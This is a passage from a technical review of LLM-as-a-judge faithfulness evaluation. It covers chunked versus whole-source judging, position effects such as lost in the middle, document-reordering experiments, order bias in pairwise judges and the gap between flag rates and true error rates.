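*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later combined the two procedures. A judge first labels each claim as supported by, contradicted by or absent from each of several overlapping pieces of the source. The claim counts as contradicted if any piece contradicts it, and otherwise as supported if any piece supports it. The judge then checks the claim again against the whole source, using the earlier result as a hint about where to look.

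Their example is a claim that verified new users can extend a free trial once by seven days. One sentence of the source limits the extension to free trials, another limits it to verified new users, and a later one sets the length at seven days. No piece contains all three sentences, so the first stage finds no support. The second stage can combine them and accept the claim.

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this second stage raised the share of unfaithful answers caught from 65.5% to 71.8% on RAGTruth++, a relabelled set of 408 answers. On a larger relabelled set, the share rose from 88.1% to 92.0%, but false alarms also rose and the F1 score, which combines the two, did not change. False alarms did not fall on either set. This fits poorly with Yu and colleagues' suggestion that the second stage helps most where evidence is spread over several pieces, because recovering scattered support should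 mainly reduce false alarms. To catch more unfaithful answers, the second stage must have overturned some earlier acceptances, so the first stage had been too lenient with some claims, as expected from the calculation above.

The extra rule about contradictions can also cause faithful answers to be flagged, because every added piece is another chance to find a false contradiction. With pieces of 25 sentences, about 77% of flagged answers were unfaithful. With pieces of 15 sentences, the figure was 68%, and it dropped to 64% when more overlap increased the number of pieces.

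### Searching for evidence first

Another approach is to show the judge only the source passages most relevant to the claim. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, retrieved the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence, scored the summary sentence against each one together with its neighbours, and kept the highest score. Adding two neighbours on each side raised MiniCheck's average support score from 0.47 to 0.60 on legal judgments and from 0.11 to 0.19 on short stories. On questions about scientific papers, the score fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

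Mujahid and colleagues read the mostly rising scores as a sign that retrieval with more context improves the assessment. They had no human labels for these summaries, so they can't confirm this from the scores alone. The rise is consistent with the 500-token test, where a judge that saw more text accepted more claims. The low scores on the stories are also suspicious, since experts wrote those summaries and presumably got most of the plot right. The search probably often missed some of the evidence the judge needed.

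Retrieval is still common. In *HalluHard* (2026), a test of hallucination in multi-turn conversations, the judge gets at most about 1,500 words of retrieved text for each claim. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of errors in peer reviews, specialised judges get passages found by keyword search, while general models such as GPT-5.2 are also tested on the full paper.

### Judges with longer inputs

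Newer trained judges can more often read a source whole. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) extended a small judge's input from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens and tested it on sources averaging 17,500. It caught 55% of the hallucinations that a model had inserted, whereas a judge limited to 8,000 tokens caught 6%. The shorter limit cut off the end of the source in 95% of the examples, so this is strong evidence against truncation. It doesn't show that whole sources work better than merged pieces. Liu and colleagues argue that merging fails when evidence spans sections, but they did not include it in the comparison.

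A longer limit also doesn't guarantee that the judge uses everything within it. In a separate test, the extended model had to predict a hidden word from an earlier passage. It did so reliably when the passage was up to about 2,000 tokens away, but struggled at 4,000 or more.

*LongNovel* (2026) makes the comparison on much longer sources. Its 600 test summaries cover fiction passages of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, and half of the summaries contain hallucinations. The judges include GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One method gives the judge the complete text. Another matches each short segment of the summary to a window of the source and accepts the summary only if every segment passes. The benchmark was difficult for current models. To detect many of the hallucinations, the judge must connect events from different chapters, which is where a narrow window is most likely to fail.

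The two main studies give conflicting advice. Godbole and Jia recommend judges that can read the whole source where possible. Wan and colleagues recommend judging each document separately and taking the highest score, so that the order of the documents can't affect the verdict. The position of evidence within a document can still affect it. Separate judging suits a collection of news articles if each claim comes from one of them. It is riskier for a contract, a novel or a summary that compares several articles, because a true claim may have no single passage that supports it.

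## How the judge's accuracy changes when the evidence moves

Judging documents separately costs more and can miss evidence spread over several of them, so avoiding order effects is a good reason to do it only if their order changes the verdicts of a judge that reads them all at once. Wan and colleagues expected it to, because of an earlier finding about question answering known as "lost in the middle".

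### Lost in the middle and its causes

In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models a question and a set of documents, and varied the position of the document that contained the answer. The models were most accurate when it was near the beginning or the end, so accuracy plotted against position forms a U. With 20 documents, accuracy was 15–20% lower when the answer was in positions 5 to 15 than in the first three, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

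Part of the cause is the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It processes text in layers, and in each layer every token (a word or part of a word) takes in information only from itself and earlier tokens. This gives early tokens an advantage that grows with each layer. Suppose each of ten tokens spreads its attention evenly over everything it can see. After one layer, the tenth token has drawn 10% of its information from each position. After two layers, 29% comes from the first token, 8% from the fifth and only 1% from the tenth itself, because the tokens in between already contained information from earlier ones.

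Transformers also have residual connections, which carry each token's own information forward unchanged. If these supply half of what each layer passes on, the shares in the example become 12% for the first token, 7% for the fifth, 6% for the ninth and 30% for the tenth, forming a lopsided U. Many models also encode the distance between tokens in a way that gives more weight to nearby ones. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that this partly offsets the advantage of early tokens.

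Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived the U shape for deeper networks and found it in GPT-2 and Qwen2 models before any training. Standard training did not remove it. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) combines all three causes in one theory. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the theory's predictions of each token's influence had about 85% less error than those of two simpler theories.

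A model may still be able to use evidence in a position that has little influence on its output, and further training can help. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), Hunyuan-A13B at first had trouble with facts placed 30–80% of the way through a long input. Additional training on long texts greatly reduced the problem.

Many models direct a large share of their attention to the first token, even if it means nothing, but this may be separate from position bias. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite a measurement of 46.7% in a model with 15 billion parameters. Adding a gate that lets parts of the network output nothing cut this to 4.8%. In their own experiments, attention to the first token and position bias changed independently, so fixing one might not fix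 the other. Their models had only about a million parameters, so this is weak evidence about large ones.

### How far it holds for newer models

For simple lookups, the position effect has largely disappeared. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash retrieved all 26 facts hidden in a long document, wherever they were. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports no loss in the middle for structured facts about drugs, even with 97.5% of Claude's context window full.

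A faithfulness judge has a harder task, because the evidence may be a paraphrase surrounded by similar passages. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed how much the surrounding text matters. They placed a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of a long input and filled the rest with similar problems, with or without solutions. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end to the middle.

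| Model | Solved problems, 8K tokens | Solved problems, 64K tokens | Unsolved problems, 8K tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −2 | −4 | −32 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | +2 | −36 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | +2 | −20 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −8 | −32 | −56 |

Each figure compares two sets of 50 answers, so differences of a few points mean little, but the losses among unsolved problems are far too large to be chance. These losses don't carry over directly to judges, because Zhang and colleagues moved the whole question, while a judge's instructions and claim normally stay in one place and only the evidence moves. The models often seem to have answered a different question from the one asked. In five older models, 76% of the wrong answers matched the solution to a surrounding problem when the question was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. When the surrounding text was unrelated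 prose, the accuracy of three of these five models changed by no more than four points at any length.

The test closest to a judge's work comes from fact-checking. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) gave five open models a claim and a block of evidence that either supported or refuted it. They placed the block at 11 depths in inputs of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens and filled the rest with text from Wikipedia's article on llamas.

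On the FEVEROUS dataset, Qwen2.5-7B scored between 69% and 75% when the evidence came first, depending on input length, and between 67% and 76% when it came last. When the evidence was in the middle, it scored between 52% and 63%. The model scored 62% with no evidence, so it did worse with evidence in the middle of the longest inputs than with none. Most of the drop occurred near the start of the input, as scores had already fallen to between 52% and 65% when the evidence was a tenth of the way in.

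Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, showed little of this pattern. Its accuracy was 80–84% with the evidence first, 76–83% with it in the middle and 70–81% with it at the end. This suggests that developers can't assume a judge will be less accurate when the evidence is in the middle, or that putting the evidence at the end is always safe.

*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. At 32,000 tokens, they made good use of evidence in the last tenth of the input but little use of it in the early and middle parts. Giving the models only retrieved passages removed the loss from length for the two Qwen models. Gemma3-12B still failed to combine the evidence in 802 of 3,200 examples, although retrieval missed the evidence in only 21.

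None of these tests covers the closed models released in late 2026. Very long inputs are another gap. Kimi K3 accepts a million tokens, but Rizwan and colleagues point out that its developers published benchmark scores without measuring how well it uses each part of the input. Average scores on harder tasks don't fill this gap, because a model can fail a hard search wherever the target is. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, found that GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generally did much worse as a search through a long list became harder, for example because of near-matches.

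### The reordering test

Wan and colleagues tested how the position of the evidence affects a faithfulness judge, using GPT-4o as it was in October 2024. They took the five datasets whose sources come in separate documents or sections and ranked the pieces by their similarity to the summary. They then arranged them so that the most relevant came first, in the middle or last. With five pieces, for example, the middle arrangement was 4-2-1-3-5, where 1 is the most relevant. GPT-4o judged the same summaries under each arrangement.

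The table gives balanced accuracy. The last column is the largest difference, in either direction, between the original order and any of the other three. The bottom row is calculated from the published scores.

| Dataset | Examples | Original order | Most relevant first | In the middle | Last | Largest shift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ArXiv | 146 | 57.6 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 57.0 | 2.5 |
| ChemSumm | 90 | 63.4 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 59.7 | 6.0 |
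| PubMed | 40 | 80.1 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.5 | 5.4 |
| MultiNews | 90 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 7.8 |
| DiverseSumm | 377 | 57.4 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 56.5 | 2.4 |
| Mean | | 62.1 | 63.3 | 61.7 | 63.1 | 4.8 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o judges worst when the important documents are in the middle and best when they are at the beginning. They base this on how far scores shift, on average, from those for the original order, which is 3.8 points with the important documents in the middle. They write that scores shift least with these documents at the beginning, but their table gives 3.2 points for the beginning and 3.0 for the end.

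The size of a shift is also the wrong measure for this purpose, because it counts gains and losses alike. On PubMed and MultiNews, GPT-4o scored higher with the relevant material in the middle than in the original order, and both gains add to the 3.8. When the three arrangements are compared directly, the middle scores lowest on ArXiv and ChemSumm and ties for lowest on MultiNews. Putting the most relevant material first gives the lowest score on PubMed and DiverseSumm. The supposed advantage of the beginning over the end averages 0.2 points, and the end scores higher on three of the five datasets.

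The averages also depend on the weight given to each dataset. If every example counts equally, the original order scores 58.8%, the last position 58.6%, the first 58.2% and the middle 57.3%. The middle remains the lowest, but the ranking of the other three is reversed.

### What survives the sampling error

When balanced accuracy is near 50% and the two classes are the same size, its standard error is about 0.5/√n for n examples. This gives a standard error of about 5 points for MultiNews and ChemSumm, 4 for ArXiv and 2.6 for DiverseSumm. For PubMed, where the score is 80%, the standard error is about 6 points. Unequal classes make these standard errors larger.

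Comparing two orders is more precise than these figures suggest, because both use the same examples and only verdicts that change affect the difference in accuracy. If a share d of the verdicts changes, the standard error of the difference is at most about √(d/n), again with equal classes. The published table doesn't include error bars or d. If a tenth of the verdicts change, the standard error is at most about 5.0 points for PubMed, 3.3 for MultiNews and ChemSumm, 2.6 for ArXiv and 1.6 for DiverseSumm.

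On that assumption, only the 7.8-point shift on MultiNews is more than two standard errors from zero. It is the largest of 15 comparisons, and chance alone would produce at least one shift that large roughly a quarter of the time. The 1.6-point gap between the first and middle positions, averaged over the datasets, is about one standard error. The shifts on ArXiv and DiverseSumm are no larger than the differences between GPT-4o's runs on supposedly identical input, which reach 3.9 points.

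The MultiNews result is odd in other ways. The dataset's articles were originally in random order, so the most relevant one could be first, in the middle or last. The original score should therefore be close to the average of the three arrangements, 57.8%, but it is 52.2%, lower than all three. On DiverseSumm, which was also in random order, the original score is higher than all three. MultiNews also has the shortest sources, averaging 3.4 articles and 767 words, so a model that loses track of long inputs should have the least trouble there. Its "middle" is often just the second of three short articles.

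The test may also have missed a real effect. A summary of ten articles draws on several of them, but the articles are ranked by their relevance to the whole summary, so putting the most relevant one first can leave the evidence for a particular sentence in the middle. To isolate the effect, an experimenter would need to know which article supports each sentence and move only that one.

The results give some reason to suspect that order affects GPT-4o's verdicts, and they weakly suggest that its accuracy is lowest when the evidence is in the middle. They can't establish how large the effect is or whether accuracy is higher when the evidence comes first.

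As in the 500-token test, opposite changes in sensitivity and specificity can cancel out in balanced accuracy. Suppose moving the evidence lowers a judge's sensitivity from 90% to 84% and raises its specificity from 60% to 66%. Balanced accuracy stays at 75%, but if 10% of the claims are unsupported, the flag rate rises from 15% to 21% and the system appears to have become much worse.

### Order effects in comparing two answers

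Order effects are much better documented for judges that choose between two answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), all the judges tested had a strong position bias, and most favoured the first answer. *JudgeLM* (2023) describes a model trained specifically to judge answers that still favoured the first one.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested newer judges on much longer answers. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, has 1,966 outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens. In two of its datasets, WP-Bench (263 pairs of creative writing) and MA (90 pairs of medical reviews), the judge compares pairs, and they presented each pair in both orders. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the judge chose the same position both times, and so a different answer each time.

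An inconsistent pair always counts as half right, because one of its two verdicts matches the human preference. This lets us calculate each judge's accuracy on the remaining pairs, shown in the last column.

| Judge | Inconsistent, MA (%) | Inconsistent, WP-Bench (%) | Accuracy, WP-Bench (%) | Accuracy on consistent WP-Bench pairs (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 23.3 | 10.6 | 55.9 | 57 |
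| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 21.1 | 16.0 | 61.6 | 64 |
| GLM-5.1 | 33.3 | 17.9 | 59.1 | 61 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 37.8 | 21.3 | 63.9 | 68 |
| Qwen3-Max | 38.9 | 43.0 | 58.8 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.6 | 46.0 | 52.7 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.6 | 62.0 | 58.4 | 72 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.9 | 78.7 | 51.1 | 55 |

A judge that chose at random would be inconsistent on half the pairs. GPT-4o-mini was inconsistent on 78.7% of WP-Bench pairs, so it must have been choosing largely by position. GPT-5.2 was inconsistent on 55.6% of MA pairs, but there were only 90, so it could have been choosing at random. The inconsistency rate doesn't show which position a judge prefers, so *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists a separate measure, preference fairness, for the direction of the bias.

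Consistent judges are also not always accurate. Kimi-K2.6 was the most consistent judge on WP-Bench but agreed with the human preference only slightly more often than chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its choice on most pairs, but when it kept to one answer, it was right about 72% of the time. Switching on thinking, so that the model reasons before its verdict, made Qwen3-32B less consistent on both datasets, although its accuracy on WP-Bench improved slightly.

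*Judging the Judges* (Shi et al., 2024) found that the gap in quality between the two answers strongly influenced position bias, while the length of the prompt had only a weak influence. A small preference for one position can decide the outcome when the answers are close in quality, but it rarely does when one is clearly better. Creative writing, where preferences are subjective, probably contains many close cases.

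The rates in the table don't predict how a faithfulness judge will behave when its documents change position, because a judge can prefer the first of two answers and still find evidence anywhere in a source.

### Remedies and their costs

A developer can first check whether document order affects a judge's verdicts by running the calibration set twice in the original order and once with the documents shuffled. If shuffling changes no more verdicts than repeating the run does, there is little to correct. The developer should count the changes separately for supported and unsupported claims.

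Judging each document separately and taking the maximum verdict removes the effect of document order, but it costs about twice as much and can miss evidence spread across several documents.

**Averaging over orders** takes two calls when there are two answers, and it removes any overall advantage for one position. If the judge's preference changes with the order, the pair becomes a tie, so GPT-4o-mini would have given a usable preference on only 21% of the WP-Bench pairs. Averaging is more expensive for source documents. Ten documents have over 3.6 million possible orders, although ten rotations put each document in each position once. At the price Wan and colleagues paid for whole-source runs, ten rotations would cost about $370, compared with $80 for judging the documents separately.

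Averaging also doesn't recover evidence that the judge overlooks in most positions. If the judge finds the evidence only in the first two and last two of ten positions, four of the ten rotations give "supported", and a majority vote rejects the claim. Accepting the claim if any rotation gives "supported" would fix this case, but it would also give unsupported claims ten chances of being accepted. It may be more useful to have a person check the claim when the rotations disagree.

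**Moving the relevant documents.** *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends keeping only the three to five most relevant passages, or putting the best ones at the start and end. This requires only a search step, but its benefit depends on the task. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), reordering the input raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 28.5% to 39.9% on a test where the question and the hidden fact share few words, from 83.5% to 92.2% on another retrieval test, but only from 79.6% to 80.1% on question answering. Changing how the model encodes positions reached 46.1% on the first test, but requires access to the model's internals. With GPT-4o as the judge, putting the most relevant material first gave a lower score than the original order on three of Wan and colleagues' five datasets.

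In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two small judges to state the probability p that the second answer is better. The reward was 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the label favours the second answer and 0 otherwise. They used 50,000 prompts, with labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and added a copy of each pair with the answers swapped and the label reversed.

Training raised the share of pairs on which the judge kept its choice after the answers were swapped from 73% to 89% for Gemma-2-9B and from 50% to 90% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Asking the untrained models to reason first gave 81% for Gemma and 64% for Qwen. Li and colleagues describe the bias as nearly eliminated, but the trained judges still changed their choice on about one pair in ten. Training requires a model with open weights and a large set of labels, but it adds no extra calls per judgment. A similar method for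 faithfulness would train the judge on the same claim with its documents in several orders and the same label each time. Li and colleagues tested only comparisons between answers, so it isn't known whether this would work as well.

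## Telling the judge's position effects from the summariser's

Researchers also use judges to find where in a long source a summariser goes wrong. They score the summary sentences that draw on each part of the source and plot the scores by position. A dip in the middle may mean that the summariser handles the middle badly or that the judge overlooks evidence there. The judge's errors could produce the dip even if the summariser were equally faithful throughout.

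Suppose 90% of a summariser's claims are supported, whichever part of the source they come from. The judge's specificity is 0.70 everywhere. Its sensitivity is 0.95 when the evidence is near either end of the source and 0.85 when it is in the middle. The share of claims that it accepts is then:

- at the ends, 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885;
- in the middle, 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.795.

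The share of claims the judge accepts drops from 88.5% to 79.5%, and the summariser caused none of that drop. Correcting both figures with the judge's average sensitivity and specificity would still leave a drop. Sensitivity matters most here because nine claims in ten are supported. A ten-point fall in specificity would change the accepted share by only one point.

A judge's errors can also hide a real dip in faithfulness. If only 80% of the claims from the middle were supported, and the judge's specificity there fell to 0.375 while its sensitivity stayed at 0.95, it would accept 88.5% of those claims, the same rate as at every other position.

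### Coverage and faithfulness

Wan and colleagues tested whether summaries are less faithful to the documents in the middle of the input. Scoring the whole summary against each document mixes faithfulness with coverage, which is how much the summary takes from each document. In their example, a summary of five documents has five sentences, each faithful to a different document. Each document supports only one of the sentences, so the summary scores 20% against each, although it contains no errors. It would score zero against a document it ignores.

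To remove the effect of coverage, they scored each sentence against every document and kept only the highest score. The document with that score is probably the one the sentence is about, so they counted the score towards that document's position. In the example, all five positions now score 100%. A document that the summary ignores has no matching sentences and therefore no score.

This correction relies on the judge to match sentences to documents. The rule assigns each sentence to the document with the highest score, even if that score is low and the sentence is invented. A true sentence that combines two documents can also score badly against both. As a check, Wan and colleagues repeated the matching with SuperPAL, a model trained to align summary sentences with source sentences. The curves had similar shapes, and the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.74.

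*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) did not make this correction. Ma had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 40 sets of three news articles on abortion (one for abortion rights, one against and one neutral), with each set presented in all six orders. On BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, the summaries were closest to whichever article came first. SummaC, a measure of factual support, showed no significant effect of position. However, Ma scored the whole summary against each article separately, and much of a balanced summary of opposing articles lacks support in any one of them. The SummaC result therefore doesn't show that the summaries were equally faithful to all three.

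Coverage also varies with position. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026), models covered the middle videos less well than those at the edges. In one four-video test, this gap grew from 2.3 to 4.2 points when the requested length rose from two sentences per video to six. The gap concerns omissions, so it doesn't show that the summaries contain more errors about the middle videos.

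### The U-shaped curve

Wan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, two Llama 3.1 models and two Mixtral models on five datasets, with 100 examples from each. Four of the datasets had five documents or sections per example, and the fifth, DiverseSumm, had ten. For a sixth dataset, SummHay, they reused existing summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each SummHay example had 100 documents and about 88,000 words. They scored the summaries with MiniCheck because it was cheaper than GPT-4o.

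On ArXiv, PubMed and MultiNews, most models were less faithful to the middle documents than to the first and last. There were several exceptions:

- The Mixtral models favoured the beginning, especially on ArXiv.
- On DiverseSumm, the scores followed more of a straight line. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the task explicitly asks for a synthesis of the documents.
- On SummHay, GPT-4o and Claude dipped in the middle, but Gemini did better there than at the ends, with a lower average score.

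A fifth dataset, MultiXScience, which consists of short research abstracts, is harder to classify. Wan and colleagues first list its results as U-shaped but later describe them as favouring the beginning.

MiniCheck processed each document separately, so the order of the documents could not affect its verdicts. This rules out the most obvious way for the judge to cause the dip. GPT-4o, used as a second judge on four of the datasets, also gave a U shape for ArXiv, PubMed and MultiNews.

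The judge could still cause a dip if the middle documents are harder to check. In ArXiv and PubMed, the pieces are sections of a paper, so the middle usually contains methods and results. These technical sections may be harder both to summarise and to judge, and a second judge could have the same difficulty. MultiNews is better evidence because its articles are in random order. Wan and colleagues had no human labels for any of these summaries, so they couldn't measure the judge's accuracy at each position.

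### Reordering the summariser's input

They also ran the reordering test on GPT-4o as a summariser, this time ranking the documents by their similarity to a reference summary. DiverseSumm has no reference summaries, so they left it out. The table gives MiniCheck's faithfulness scores, with means calculated from the published figures.

| Dataset | Original order | Most relevant first | In the middle | Last |
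|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ArXiv | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |
| Mean | 83.7 | 80.9 | 80.6 | 85.5 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that summaries are generally most faithful when the documents are in their original order or the most relevant document comes first. But putting the most relevant document first doesn't give the highest score on any dataset, and on ArXiv and PubMed, placing it in the middle does. They compare positions by how much the score changes from the original order, whether it rises or falls, as they did when testing the judge.

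Many of the differences are also small. If sentences were independent, the standard error of a difference would be about 1.5 points on ArXiv, PubMed and MultiNews and 2.5 points on MultiXScience. Sentences from the same summary are probably not independent, so the true standard errors are likely to be higher. On MultiXScience, the middle position scores 5.5 points lower than the first, which is some evidence of a dip.

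The largest difference is on SummHay, where GPT-4o scored 21.9 points higher with the most relevant documents last than first. Because MiniCheck scores the documents separately, the judge's own order effect can't explain this. The difference suggests that GPT-4o relied heavily on the end of a very long input, as Wan and colleagues propose, but it doesn't support a U shape.

### Adding more documents

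In another test, models summarised one document, then two, and so on. On PubMed and ArXiv, faithfulness fell and then rose. On MultiNews it rose steadily for most models, and on MultiXScience it fell. Wan and colleagues suggest that models shift their focus to the later documents once the input is long enough.

The maximum rule could explain part of the rise, since each added document gives the judge another chance to find false support. If that chance were 5% per document and independent across documents, the judge would accept 5% of unsupported claims with one document and 23% with five. If one claim in ten were unsupported, the score would rise by almost two points without any change in the summariser.

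*From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) used a judge that didn't have to read the sources. The datasets came with a list of the main points in each document, and GPT-4o mini compared these with the points in the summary. As the number of documents rose from two to ten, the share of summary points with no match changed by at most about five percentage points for most models, but rose by up to ten percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. This share includes true but irrelevant points, which counted as hallucinations because the summaries were supposed to cover one subtopic, so it is not quite an error rate.

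### Errors near the end of long summaries

Belem and colleagues also found more unmatched points in the later parts of summaries, regardless of the number of documents. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) studies this pattern in detail. The pattern relates to a claim's position in the output, unlike the U-shaped curve, which relates to the position of the source material.

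Yang and colleagues tested six models, mainly on Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The long summaries could be up to 30% as long as the source. A language model split each sentence into separate facts, and a small MiniCheck model scored each fact against pieces of the source, keeping the highest score. They then divided each summary into five equal parts and subtracted the score of the last part from the average of the first four. They call this difference "sensitivity", but it appears as "late drop" in the table below to avoid confusion with the judge's sensitivity.

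The second judge is an open hallucination detector from Vectara. Its figures and the human figure are averages calculated from the published results for each source length.

| Summariser | First four parts | Last part | Late drop, MiniCheck | Late drop, second judge | Late drop, human labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.5 | 75 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.3 | 77 | 5.3 | – | – |
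| Gemma-3-4B | 83.8 | 79 | 4.8 | – | – |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.8 | 79 | 4.8 | 6.6 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.8 | 76 | 4.8 | 8.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.5 | 84 | −0.5 | 4.5 | – |

The human labels are the strongest evidence that the summariser causes the drop. For Llama-3.1-8B, the drop was larger in the human labels than in MiniCheck's scores, so MiniCheck did not create it. A weak judge would be expected to understate the drop. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same in every part, the measured drop is the true drop multiplied by Youden's J. A J of about one third would reduce a true drop of 16.5 points to 5.5. However, the drop in the human labels varies from 7 to 25 points between source lengths, so the average is imprecise.

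Whether Qwen is the exception, as Yang and colleagues treat it, depends on the judge. With the second judge, Qwen's score also fell in the last part at seven of the eight source lengths. A third judge, based on GPT-4, found the most errors in the last part of Llama-3.1-8B's long summaries at every length, but in the last part of GPT-4o mini's at only four of the eight.

The judges' own accuracy wasn't checked for a similar pattern. MiniCheck scores one fact at a time, so it has no direct information about the fact's position in the summary. But the facts near the end may be of a different kind. One summary of a tennis player's career ends by calling her a promising athlete who inspires other players, and MiniCheck gave the claims about inspiration scores of 0.11 and 0.15. The prompt had asked for an "engaging" summary, so some of the late errors may be flourishes of this sort. Measuring the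 judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each part of the summary would show whether it scores such claims too low.

The drop also appeared in other kinds of text. For Llama-3.1-8B's long summaries, it averaged 4.3 points on scientific papers from ArXiv, 4.8 on medical papers and 2.9 on government reports. For news articles, Yang and colleagues compared the model's summaries with human-written ones. The model's score fell below 0.6 in the last part, while the score for the human-written summaries dipped in the middle and recovered. This suggests that the drop is not simply due to how people end summaries or how MiniCheck scores them.

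### Attention and possible remedies

Yang and colleagues suggest that as a summary grows, models rely more on their own earlier text and less on the source. In Llama, they measured nearly three times as much attention for the last sentence of the summary as for the first or middle one. In Qwen, attention was similar for all three. They attribute this to Qwen's sliding-window attention, which limits how many earlier tokens each token can attend to. Switching it off increased the late drop in faithfulness in most of their tests.

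This explanation has two problems. First, Qwen's sliding window was set to 16,000 tokens, which is long enough to hold an 8,000-token source and its summary, so switching it off should have had no effect. Second, Gemma also uses a sliding window, of only 1,024 tokens, yet it had a late drop of 4.8 points.

They then tried four remedies for Llama-3.1-8B on 7,000-token sources, where the drop was 10.3 points. Summarising the source in chunks and merging the results reduced the drop to 2.0. It was 6.5 with a model trained to write long outputs and 7.0 with a faster form of attention. A decoding method meant to keep the text closer to the source increased it to 15.8. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B had a drop of only 6.5 at this length, so the apparent gains from the long-output model and the faster attention could easily be noise.

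Wan and colleagues had less success with merging. With GPT-4o, both merging and updating a summary one document at a time gave less faithful summaries than the ordinary prompt. Telling the model to focus on certain documents sometimes helped, but not always with those documents. On PubMed, telling it to focus on the top documents gave the best score for the middle ones. The two studies used different models and summary lengths, so merging may help a small model with long outputs but not GPT-4o with short ones.

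### Checks that separate the two causes

The table shows which checks the two studies made.

| Check | Wan and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each document or piece alone | Yes | Yes |
| Use a second judge | GPT-4o, four datasets | Yes, several |
| Compare with human labels by position | No | Llama-3.1-8B only |
| Plant errors at known positions | No | No |
| Score human-written summaries too | No | News only |

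Judging each document alone removes the effect of document order but not differences in how hard the documents are to check. A second judge helps only if its weaknesses differ from the first one's. Human labels deal with both problems, but they require someone to read the source for each claim.

Planted errors take less work, because the experimenter already knows which claims are wrong and where the relevant passage is. The share of these errors that the judge catches at each position gives its specificity there. Detecting the false dip in the opening calculation, where only sensitivity changed, also requires supported claims with evidence at known positions.

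*LongNovel* has both altered and faithful summaries, but its main results give accuracy by source length instead of position. Claude Sonnet 4.5's balanced accuracy fell from 75.5% at 16,000 tokens to 67.0% at 100,000, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 78.5% to 83.0%. These figures can't show whether either judge has more trouble with the middle of the source.

Human-written summaries provide another control. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human summaries of scientific papers scored higher for faithfulness than model summaries, by 0.26 for the shortest third of the papers and 0.57 for the longest. If longer papers only made the judge worse at distinguishing supported from unsupported claims, the gap should shrink. The wider gap suggests that the models' summaries became less faithful relative to the human ones as papers got longer.

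An experimenter can test a judge that reads all the documents at once by keeping the summaries fixed and rotating the documents in the judge's input. If the low scores stay with the same documents, the cause is the summariser or the difficulty of those documents. If the low scores move to the documents now in the middle, the cause is the judge.

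## Why the share of flagged claims is not the error rate

A judge that overlooks evidence in some positions will misreport error rates, but so will a judge that is equally accurate wherever the evidence appears. The share of claims a judge flags equals the error rate only if it wrongly flags as many claims as it wrongly accepts.

Suppose a share e of a system's claims is unsupported. The judge rejects a share q0 of them, which contributes q0·e to the flag rate. The other 1 − e of the claims are supported, and the judge wrongly rejects a share 1 − q1 of those. The expected flag rate is therefore

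F = q0·e + (1 − q1)(1 − e).

Subtracting e gives the quantification bias:

F − e = (1 − q1)(1 − e) − (1 − q0)e.

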